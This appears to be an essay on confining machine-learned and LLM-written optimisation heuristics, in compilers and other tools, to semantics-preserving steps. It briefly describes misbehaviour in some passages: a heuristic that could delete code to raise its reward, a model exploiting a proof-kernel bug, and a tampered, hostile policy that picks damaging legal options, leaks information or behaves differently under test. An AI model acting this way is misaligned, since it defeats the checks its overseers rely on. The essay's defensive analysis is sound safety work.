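A model can also write a heuristic, which should be safer because a heuristic affects only profitability. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini models to write LLVM's inlining heuristic in C++. The system builds a compiler with each proposed heuristic, measures the programs it produces, and has the model refine the most promising versions. A separate tuner adjusts the numbers in the code.

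The best heuristic for size has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's hand-written one, and reduced the size of a Google search application by 5.23 percent. Across more than ten other production programs, it reduced size by 8.79 percent on average, slightly more than the 8.52 percent from MLGO's neural network. Another heuristic made Clang 0.61 percent faster than the hand-written one did. The gain is small, but Clang was already heavily optimized, and the attempts that started from scratch had not beaten the hand-written heuristic.

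Chen and colleagues write that LLVM checks legality before it runs the heuristic, so the compiler's output is always correct. This follows for a neural network that can only return a number, but a heuristic written in C++ could also change the program. It receives the call site as an object that it could modify, and the model writing it may include any of LLVM's header files. A heuristic could delete the call and then return "don't inline", which would shrink the program and raise the reward.

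Both published heuristics only read the program, and neither writes code for it. They differ in where the legality check happens. For the speed heuristic, fixed code that the model can't edit checks legality first. For the size heuristic, the model wrote the whole function that would normally contain the check, and the published code has none, although LLVM may still refuse some illegal requests when it tries to carry them out.

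The size heuristic also contains a mistake that shows why confinement is useful. In several places it subtracts a penalty from a threshold and takes the larger of the result and zero, to keep the threshold from becoming negative. But the threshold is an unsigned number, so a result below zero wraps around to a very large one. Subtracting 5 from 0 gives 4,294,967,291, and the heuristic would then approve a function of almost any size. This may never happen in a real program. If it did, the program would become larger but would still work, as long as the legality check was in place.

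A narrower interface would limit what the heuristic can access. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote code that combines 38 measurements of the call site, and this saved 4.27 percent instead of 5.23. This code still runs inside the compiler and could in principle write to its memory. A small formula language like the one Stephenson and colleagues used in 2003 would prevent that, and so would running the heuristic in a separate process that can only return yes or no. Engineers can also review 143 lines of C++ before a release, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

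### Predicting what is legal

Tiwari, Hakimi and Baghdadi (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model for Predicting Transformation Legality*, trained a network to predict whether a sequence of loop transformations preserves semantics, which a confined heuristic leaves the compiler to determine. For example, a loop that sets `a[i] = a[i-1] + 1` for `i` from 1 to 3, with every element initially 0, produces 1, 2, 3. If the compiler reverses the loop, the result is 1, 1, 1, because each step reads an element that the loop hasn't updated yet. An exact check finds such dependencies by analysing which memory locations each step reads and writes, but it can be slow.

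The network was about ten times as fast as the exact check. On randomly generated programs, 92 percent of the sequences it classified as legal were legal, and it recognized 90 percent of the legal ones. Its predictions are good, but they can't guarantee that a sequence is legal. At these rates, it accepted roughly 50,000 illegal sequences in a test set of 1.21 million.

Tiwari and colleagues use the network only to train another model, which chooses the transformations. Exact legality checks took about 30 percent of the training time. With the network's predictions instead, training completed 1.18 million steps in 24 hours rather than 0.64 million, but the programs that the resulting model transformed were about 4 percent slower on average. When random guesses replaced the legality check, the programs reached only 62 percent of their speed with exact checks.

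The paper assumes that an exact check follows the predictor once the compiler is in use, so the predictor is part of the policy and its mistakes only waste time. The model trained with the predictor tried 884 illegal transformations on the benchmarks, compared with 708 for the model trained with exact checks, and took 1.2 times as long to find a good result. If someone removed the exact check to save time, the predictor would become part of the trusted base, and each illegal transformation it accepted could cause a miscompilation.

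### What confinement gives up

Some of the largest improvements depend on facts that a compiler can't establish. Suppose a program keeps a list of a million numbers sorted, but searches it from beginning to end. Binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, would need about 20 comparisons instead of up to a million. The compiler can't tell that the list is always sorted, but a language model can infer it from the comments, the tests and the code that fills the list.

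Jiang and colleagues collected 120 such cases, 100 of them constructed and 20 from scientific computing projects. In each case a known change makes the program at least 5 percent faster than the best result from `-O3`, optimization across modules or optimization based on recorded profiles. Five models had to find a suitable change without seeing any test results. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct change in 94.8 percent of its attempts and a speed-up of at least 5 percent in 83.3 percent. Its correct changes made the median program run 2.1 times as fast.

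The gains were much smaller in real software. Across the five models, the median speed-up from a correct change was 1.04 to 1.29 times on the real cases and 1.95 to 7.29 times on the constructed ones. Jiang and colleagues also included only cases where they already knew of a faster version, so the results don't show how often ordinary programs could be sped up this way. Still, a 4 percent gain is well above what MLGO's register allocation policy achieved in data centres, though that policy works on any program without anyone having to study it.

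"Correct" here means that the changed program passed tests and checks written for that case. Nobody proved that it works for all inputs, and a new caller could later break an assumption it relies on, for example by adding a number to the wrong end of the sorted list.

A runtime guard can remove this risk by checking the fact first and running the old code if the fact is false. The new version is then valid for every input, so a prover could in principle check it. If the fact is that two arrays don't overlap, the guard only has to compare a few addresses. If the fact is that a list of a million numbers is sorted, the guard has to read all of them, which takes longer than most of the searches it is meant to speed up. That guard saves time only if the program can check the list once and then search it many times.

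## Whether the design extends to other parts of the toolchain

In a compiler, the program that comes in sets the standard for the program that goes out. Developers also use databases, chip design software, package managers and other tools that have to make good choices, and a learned model might make some of those choices better. Anton Ertl (2025), in *AI for optimization?*, a post to the comp.compilers discussion group, argues for confined heuristics in compilers because a mistake by the model would only produce "a slow, but still correct program". For the same argument to work in another tool, five things have to be true:

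1. The task has a reference, such as the original program, whose meaning the result has to preserve.
2. Engineers can list steps that preserve this meaning, and the list contains enough useful ones.
3. Steps that are safe one at a time stay safe in sequence.
4. The mechanism that offers the steps and carries them out is correct.
5. Something limits the harm that safe steps can still do, such as wasted time or leaked secrets.

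The theorem about confined heuristics depends on everything in this list except the limit on remaining harm, which it doesn't cover.

### One blur, three schedules

Halide, a language for image processing and similar work on large arrays, has the separation built in. The programmer writes an algorithm, which defines the value of every pixel, and a schedule, which determines when the program computes each value and where it stores it. This algorithm blurs an image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, first horizontally and then vertically:

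```
bx(x, y) = (in(x-1, y) + in(x, y) + in(x+1, y)) / 3
by(x, y) = (bx(x, y-1) + bx(x, y) + bx(x, y+1)) / 3
```

The table compares three schedules for an output of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Schedule | Values of `bx` computed | Values of `bx` stored at once |
|---|---|---|
| Compute all of `bx` first | 1,050,624 | 1,050,624 |
| Compute `bx` afresh for every output pixel | 3,145,728 | 3 |
| Work through tiles of 32 by 32 pixels | 1,114,112 | 1,088 |

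With tiles, the program does 6 percent more work than the minimum, and the stored values fit in the processor's fast memory. All three schedules produce the same picture, so a learned policy could choose among them.

*Formal Semantics for the Halide Language* (Reinking and Bernstein, 2022) examined the claim that a program's result is the same however it is scheduled. The paper found this hard to guarantee because a schedule may not only reorder the work but also compute the same value several times or use uninitialized memory. For example, if Halide divides a row of 1,000 pixels into tiles of 32, the last tile may reach past the end of the row. Halide also has to infer how large each buffer and loop must be, and a buffer that is too small causes a memory error. The formalization revealed flaws in Halide and led to improvements. Halide has a clear reference and many safe steps, but its mechanism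 needed repairs, much like LLVM's.

*HaliVer* (2024) adds two checks. The first compares the algorithm with a user-supplied specification, because a wrong algorithm produces the same wrong image under every schedule. The second looks for memory errors and conflicts between threads in the C code that Halide generates from the schedule. If the second check fails, the Halide compiler may have produced incorrect code.

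### Circuits that have to keep up with a clock

Logic synthesis turns a description of what a chip should compute into a network of gates. ABC, an open-source tool from the University of California, Berkeley, represents the network as AND gates and inverters and offers commands that restructure it. For example, (a AND b) OR (a AND c) can be rewritten as a AND (b OR c), which takes two gates instead of three. As with compiler passes, the best order of commands depends on the input, and a learned policy can choose the order for each circuit.

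Checking that behavior was preserved is easier here than in a compiler. ABC can connect the old and new circuits to the same inputs and use a solver to check whether any input makes their outputs differ. A circuit without memory has a finite number of possible inputs, so the solver can always find the answer in principle, though it may take too long in practice. Engineers who run this check at the end don't have to trust the individual commands.

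The remaining harm is more serious than in a compiler, because a slow circuit can give wrong results. On a chip that runs at 2 gigahertz, each signal has 500 picoseconds to arrive. If the longest path takes 550, the chip may store an old value. Chip designers check the timing with conventional tools before manufacture, so they should catch a bad choice in time to redesign the circuit or slow the clock. They also have to protect deliberate redundancy. A chip for a spacecraft may contain three copies of a circuit that vote on the result, in case radiation disturbs one of them. The extra copies change nothing on undamaged hardware, so a tool that preserves only the circuit's function may remove them, just as a compiler removes the code that erases a password.

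### Query plans that return the same rows

A database query describes the rows a user wants, and the database decides how to find them. Suppose a shop has ten million orders and 300 customers in Iceland, and someone asks which of those customers have bought a piano. The database can look up the 300 customers' orders in an index, or read all ten million orders and pick out the matching ones. Both plans return the same customers. The database's optimizer chooses a plan by estimating how much work each would take, and its estimates are sometimes far off.

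*Bao* (2020) presents a system that steers the optimizer with hints, such as a ban on one method of combining tables. A learned model predicts how good a plan each set of hints would produce, Bao picks a set, and the ordinary optimizer builds the plan. To keep learning, Bao also has to try hints it has little data on. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random, with plausible models more likely, and picks the hints which that model predicts will work best. When the effect of a set of hints is uncertain, some plausible models predict that it will work best, so Bao tries it now and then.

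Bao assumes that every valid set of hints leads to a plan with the correct result. This is the theorem's main premise, applied to databases. Bao makes the premise easier to satisfy by using one set of hints per query and never combining parts of different plans. With k sets of hints there are only k options, whereas ten tables can be joined one after another in 3,628,800 orders. There is also no sequence of choices in which individually safe steps could together produce a wrong result.

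A new query plan can still change the results a program receives. Unless a query specifies an order, the database may return the rows in any order, and a query for any ten purchases may return a different ten under a new plan. A program that relied on the old order can break even though the database is working correctly.

A bad plan can also run for hours. According to *HERO* (2024), Microsoft's production system QO-Advisor extends Bao's approach but changes only one hint at a time and tests the new plans against the old ones. This reduces the risk of slow queries but rules out improvements that need several hints changed at once.

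### Proofs that a small program checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, correctness depends on very little code. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The theorem statement is the reference, and the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules.

A model that searches for a proof can make bad choices without proving anything false. For example, to prove that every whole number is even or odd, it may try to prove that every whole number is even. Lean allows this step because proving one half of an "or" statement proves the whole, but the model can't finish the proof and has to go back.

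In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that its model Claude had written a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, too many for a person to check line by line. People can instead check the short statement of the theorem and rely on the kernel to check the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written kernels, in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Checking a proof with more than one gives some protection against a bug in any single kernel.

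This resembles CompCert's register allocation more than its inlining, because the kernel rejects wrong proofs after the model has written them.

### Steps that are safe only one at a time

Software deployment steps that were safe when tested can fail in sequence, because an earlier step can put the system in a state in which engineers didn't test the later one. Installing version 2 of a program may be safe, and so may returning to version 1. But if version 2 has saved its files in a new format, version 1 may be unable to read them.

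Reinforcement learning has a well-developed answer to this problem. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a component called a shield between the learner and its environment. They compute the shield in advance from a set of safety rules and a rough model of how the environment can behave. Their main example is a hot water tank:

- The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry.
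- Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.
- After the controller opens or closes the valve, the setting has to stay the same for at least three seconds.

Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and overflow the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing it with only 3 litres left is just as dangerous, because all 3 may flow out before the controller can open it again.

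Alshiekh and colleagues find these limits by treating the problem as a game. The controller sets the valve, and an opponent chooses any flows that the model of the environment permits. Let W be the set of states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the opponent does. In state g, after observation l, the safe actions are

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next state. For the tank, the game has 602 states. Every action that the shield allows leads to another state in W, and from there at least one safe action is always available.

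A compiler doesn't need to look ahead in this way. Unlike a water tank, it can stop after any step, because the program it has at that point refines the source.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, as an action mask does. It can also replace an unsafe action the learner picks with a safe one, which works even for a policy that was trained without a shield. In that case the shield has to stay in place after training, because the policy may still pick unsafe actions.

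Either way, the guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If a pipe bursts and 5 litres flow out per second, the shield no longer guarantees anything. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way to generate the model automatically from a simulated environment, so users don't have to write or inspect it. In one test, an agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and the shield uses a threshold for the probability of falling in. This works well in a simulator, where the model can match the environment exactly, but somebody has to check how well the model matches a production server or a water tank.

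### Changes that are meant to alter behaviour

Much of what developers do has no reference program whose behavior should be preserved. Suppose the function `price` from the first example should charge members 3 per item instead of 4. Every program that refines the old one still charges 4, so the legal set contains no correct fix.

Memory errors are a partial exception. If a program reads past the end of an array, its behaviour is undefined, so adding a bounds check is a valid refinement, but so is leaving the program unchanged. A compiler-like mechanism could let a model choose where to insert checks and guarantee that none of them breaks a working run, but not that the chosen check fixes the bug.

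New features seem even further from the design, but *lf-lean*, by the formal verification company Theorem, argues that in complex programs much of the work on new features transforms existing ones while preserving their semantics. The correctness of the new feature would then follow from the specification of the old one. Theorem's evidence comes from translating code between the proof assistants Rocq and Lean, where its tool uses the source code to derive a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy.

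Translation is the most favourable case, because the old code determines what the new code should do. The argument also covers features such as exporting an existing report in another file format. It doesn't cover features such as a shop's free delivery on orders over 50 euros. If a customer orders goods for 60 euros and returns half of them, nothing in the existing code determines who pays for delivery. For such a feature, a mechanism could at most guarantee that the program behaves as before when the feature is switched off.

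A new version of a dependency, meaning a library that a program uses, may combine a security fix the developer wants with other changes they may not want, so preserving all the old behaviour can't be the test of a correct update. Package managers, the tools that install libraries, already restrict the choice to versions whose numbers indicate compatibility. A learned policy could be formally confined to these versions, but their compatibility is only a promise by the library's developers, and some may be old versions with known security holes.

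### Guaranteed safe AI

Where no old program can serve as the reference, someone has to write down what the result must satisfy. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
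- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The verifier has to approve every output before it takes effect, but the AI system itself can remain a black box, like a confined heuristic in a compiler. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that checking outputs might be easier than understanding the system, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Stephenson similarly found legality easier to define than profitability.

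A confined compiler heuristic is a narrow case of what Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The specification is refinement, which must hold for every input, so the compiler needs no model of how people will use the program. It still needs a precise description of the languages it reads and writes. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2 and a formal proof at level 9, and consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. CompCert's proved passes meet that minimum, but LLVM's passes, which are mostly checked by tests, fall well short, even though both compilers separate policy from mechanism in the same way.

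Their examples become harder as less of the specification is available at the start. When translating C into Rust, the source program supplies most of it. When replacing old software with a bug-free version, the specification is the old program's intended function, which an AI system has to infer from code that contains the bugs. A household robot's specification includes not harming people, and nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers a whole home.

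Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. In a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, this is 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000, so small errors matter a lot in long tasks. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker, because the system's knowledge may be stored in a neural network that nobody can read or audit. Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions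 are easier to dispute, though they may still be false.

Critics of formal verification more generally have focused on the specification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares software to a car. A database, like an engine, has a clear definition of correct behaviour, while a user interface, like a seat, depends on guidelines, demand and taste. Keles thinks software like the user interface has some provable properties but no uniform notion of correctness. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

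Compilers largely avoid this bottleneck because a single specification, "the output refines the input", applies to every pass and every program, and researchers have worked on it for decades. Few other tools have a comparable specification.

### When the safe steps are too few

A fixed list of safe transformations limits what a policy can achieve, and Zhang and colleagues consider hybrid systems the most promising approach. One hybrid would add machine-proposed rules like those from LPG to the list once a prover has verified them.

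Suppose a model proposes replacing x / 8 with a faster operation, an arithmetic right shift by three bits. For x = −1, division in C gives 0 but the shift gives −1, so the prover rejects the rule. If the model adds the condition that x is not negative, the rule is correct, and a confined policy can decide where to use it. The theorem still holds for the longer list because each new rule preserves semantics wherever its condition is met.

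This solves the problem for local patterns, but a longer list of rules makes the policy's task harder. Ten applicable rules at each of 20 steps already give 10²⁰ possible sequences. The policy usually still can't make changes that depend on facts the compiler can't establish.

The approach also requires a prover that can check the steps. Such provers exist for LLVM's IR and for circuits, but there may be no formal description of a server's behavior against which to check a change to its configuration.

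### Policies that are hostile

A model could be adversarial rather than inaccurate, for example because someone tampered with its training. The theorem would still hold, but the model could pick the worst legal option whenever that does the most damage. Its choices can also carry information, because anyone who examines the result may be able to tell which options it picked.

Good average performance doesn't protect against a hostile policy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing relies on the test inputs resembling those in real use, and that a system might recognize a test and behave differently. Bugs in the mechanism also matter more when the policy is hostile. An inaccurate policy would rarely trigger a bug that affects one sequence of passes in a million, but a hostile policy might search for that sequence.

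Engineers can reduce these risks without detecting hostility. They can limit size, memory and time to amounts that are tolerable even if the policy always reaches them. They can also give the model fewer options and less information. A policy that receives a few counts and picks one of 50 tested pass sequences can do less harm, and reveal less, than one that reads the whole program and assembles its own sequence. Both measures reduce performance, so they make the most sense for software that handles secrets or that lives depend on.

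### Mechanisms that AI writes

Keeping a model out of the trusted base achieves little if another model wrote the legality checks. In the experiments on missed LLVM optimizations, some coding agents produced rules that miscompiled programs, and a policy confined to choosing among the compiler's rules would have applied those rules like any others.

Proofs could make it less important who or what wrote the mechanism. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, but they have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

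These proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed inputs to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), which is less than "123 verified libraries" might suggest. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The same property would be valuable in a compiler because it would rule out many ways for a model's output to corrupt the compiler's memory. But a compiler pass that never crashes could still replace every addition with a subtraction, so the theorem's main premise still requires a proof that the pass preserves semantics.

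A correct proof can still leave out properties that users need. According to the slides from Lean, a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. Two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so users also need the test suite, which the new version passed, to know that it compresses files.

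In April 2026, the blog kirancodes described two bugs affecting lean-zip, an AI-written Lean library with proofs of this kind. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. It read a size from the file and allocated that much memory without checking the size. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs, which every proof about a running Lean program assumes is correct. Neither bug was in the code that the proofs covered, which is encouraging, but an attacker can still exploit bugs in the rest.

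Keles also worries that a model under pressure to produce a proof might find and exploit an error in the kernel, the program that checks proofs. Independent kernels help, and so does `comparator`, a tool that Keles says is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. If a proof covers the mechanism and more than one kernel accepts the proof, it matters little whether a person or a model wrote the code, though people still have to check the specification.

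### Choosing steps or proving results

By the end of 2026, Ertl's scepticism about language models looks too strong for models that work with a proof checker. In the post, Ertl called them "a dubious technology" for work where correctness matters, and wondered why so much research used them to write programs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues for the opposite approach, in which AI writes the code and proves it correct, and a proof checker catches the AI's mistakes. Kleppmann would prefer such code to handwritten code, which has bugs of its own.

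*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for existing software. Its AI agents proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages. The proof applies directly to the machine code for 64-bit ARM processors. It has about 6.5 million lines and rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

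The case for confining the model to semantics-preserving transformations is weaker if a proof covers the machine code. A miscompilation that violated the proved property would make the proof fail, so nobody has to trust the compiler for that property, and the compiler could use a model that rewrites code freely. Keles counts not having to trust the compiler among the main advantages of proofs about compiled programs, but still calls the trusted part "huge" because it includes descriptions of the processor and the operating system.

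The two approaches differ most when a program changes. A proof about machine code covers one compiled program, and the next release or a different compiler setting produces new code that needs a new or repaired proof. Keles puts the proofs for the 123 libraries at a billion lines. A proof that a compiler pass preserves semantics covers every program compiled with it, including programs that have no specification. The learned policy can also change without affecting the proof.
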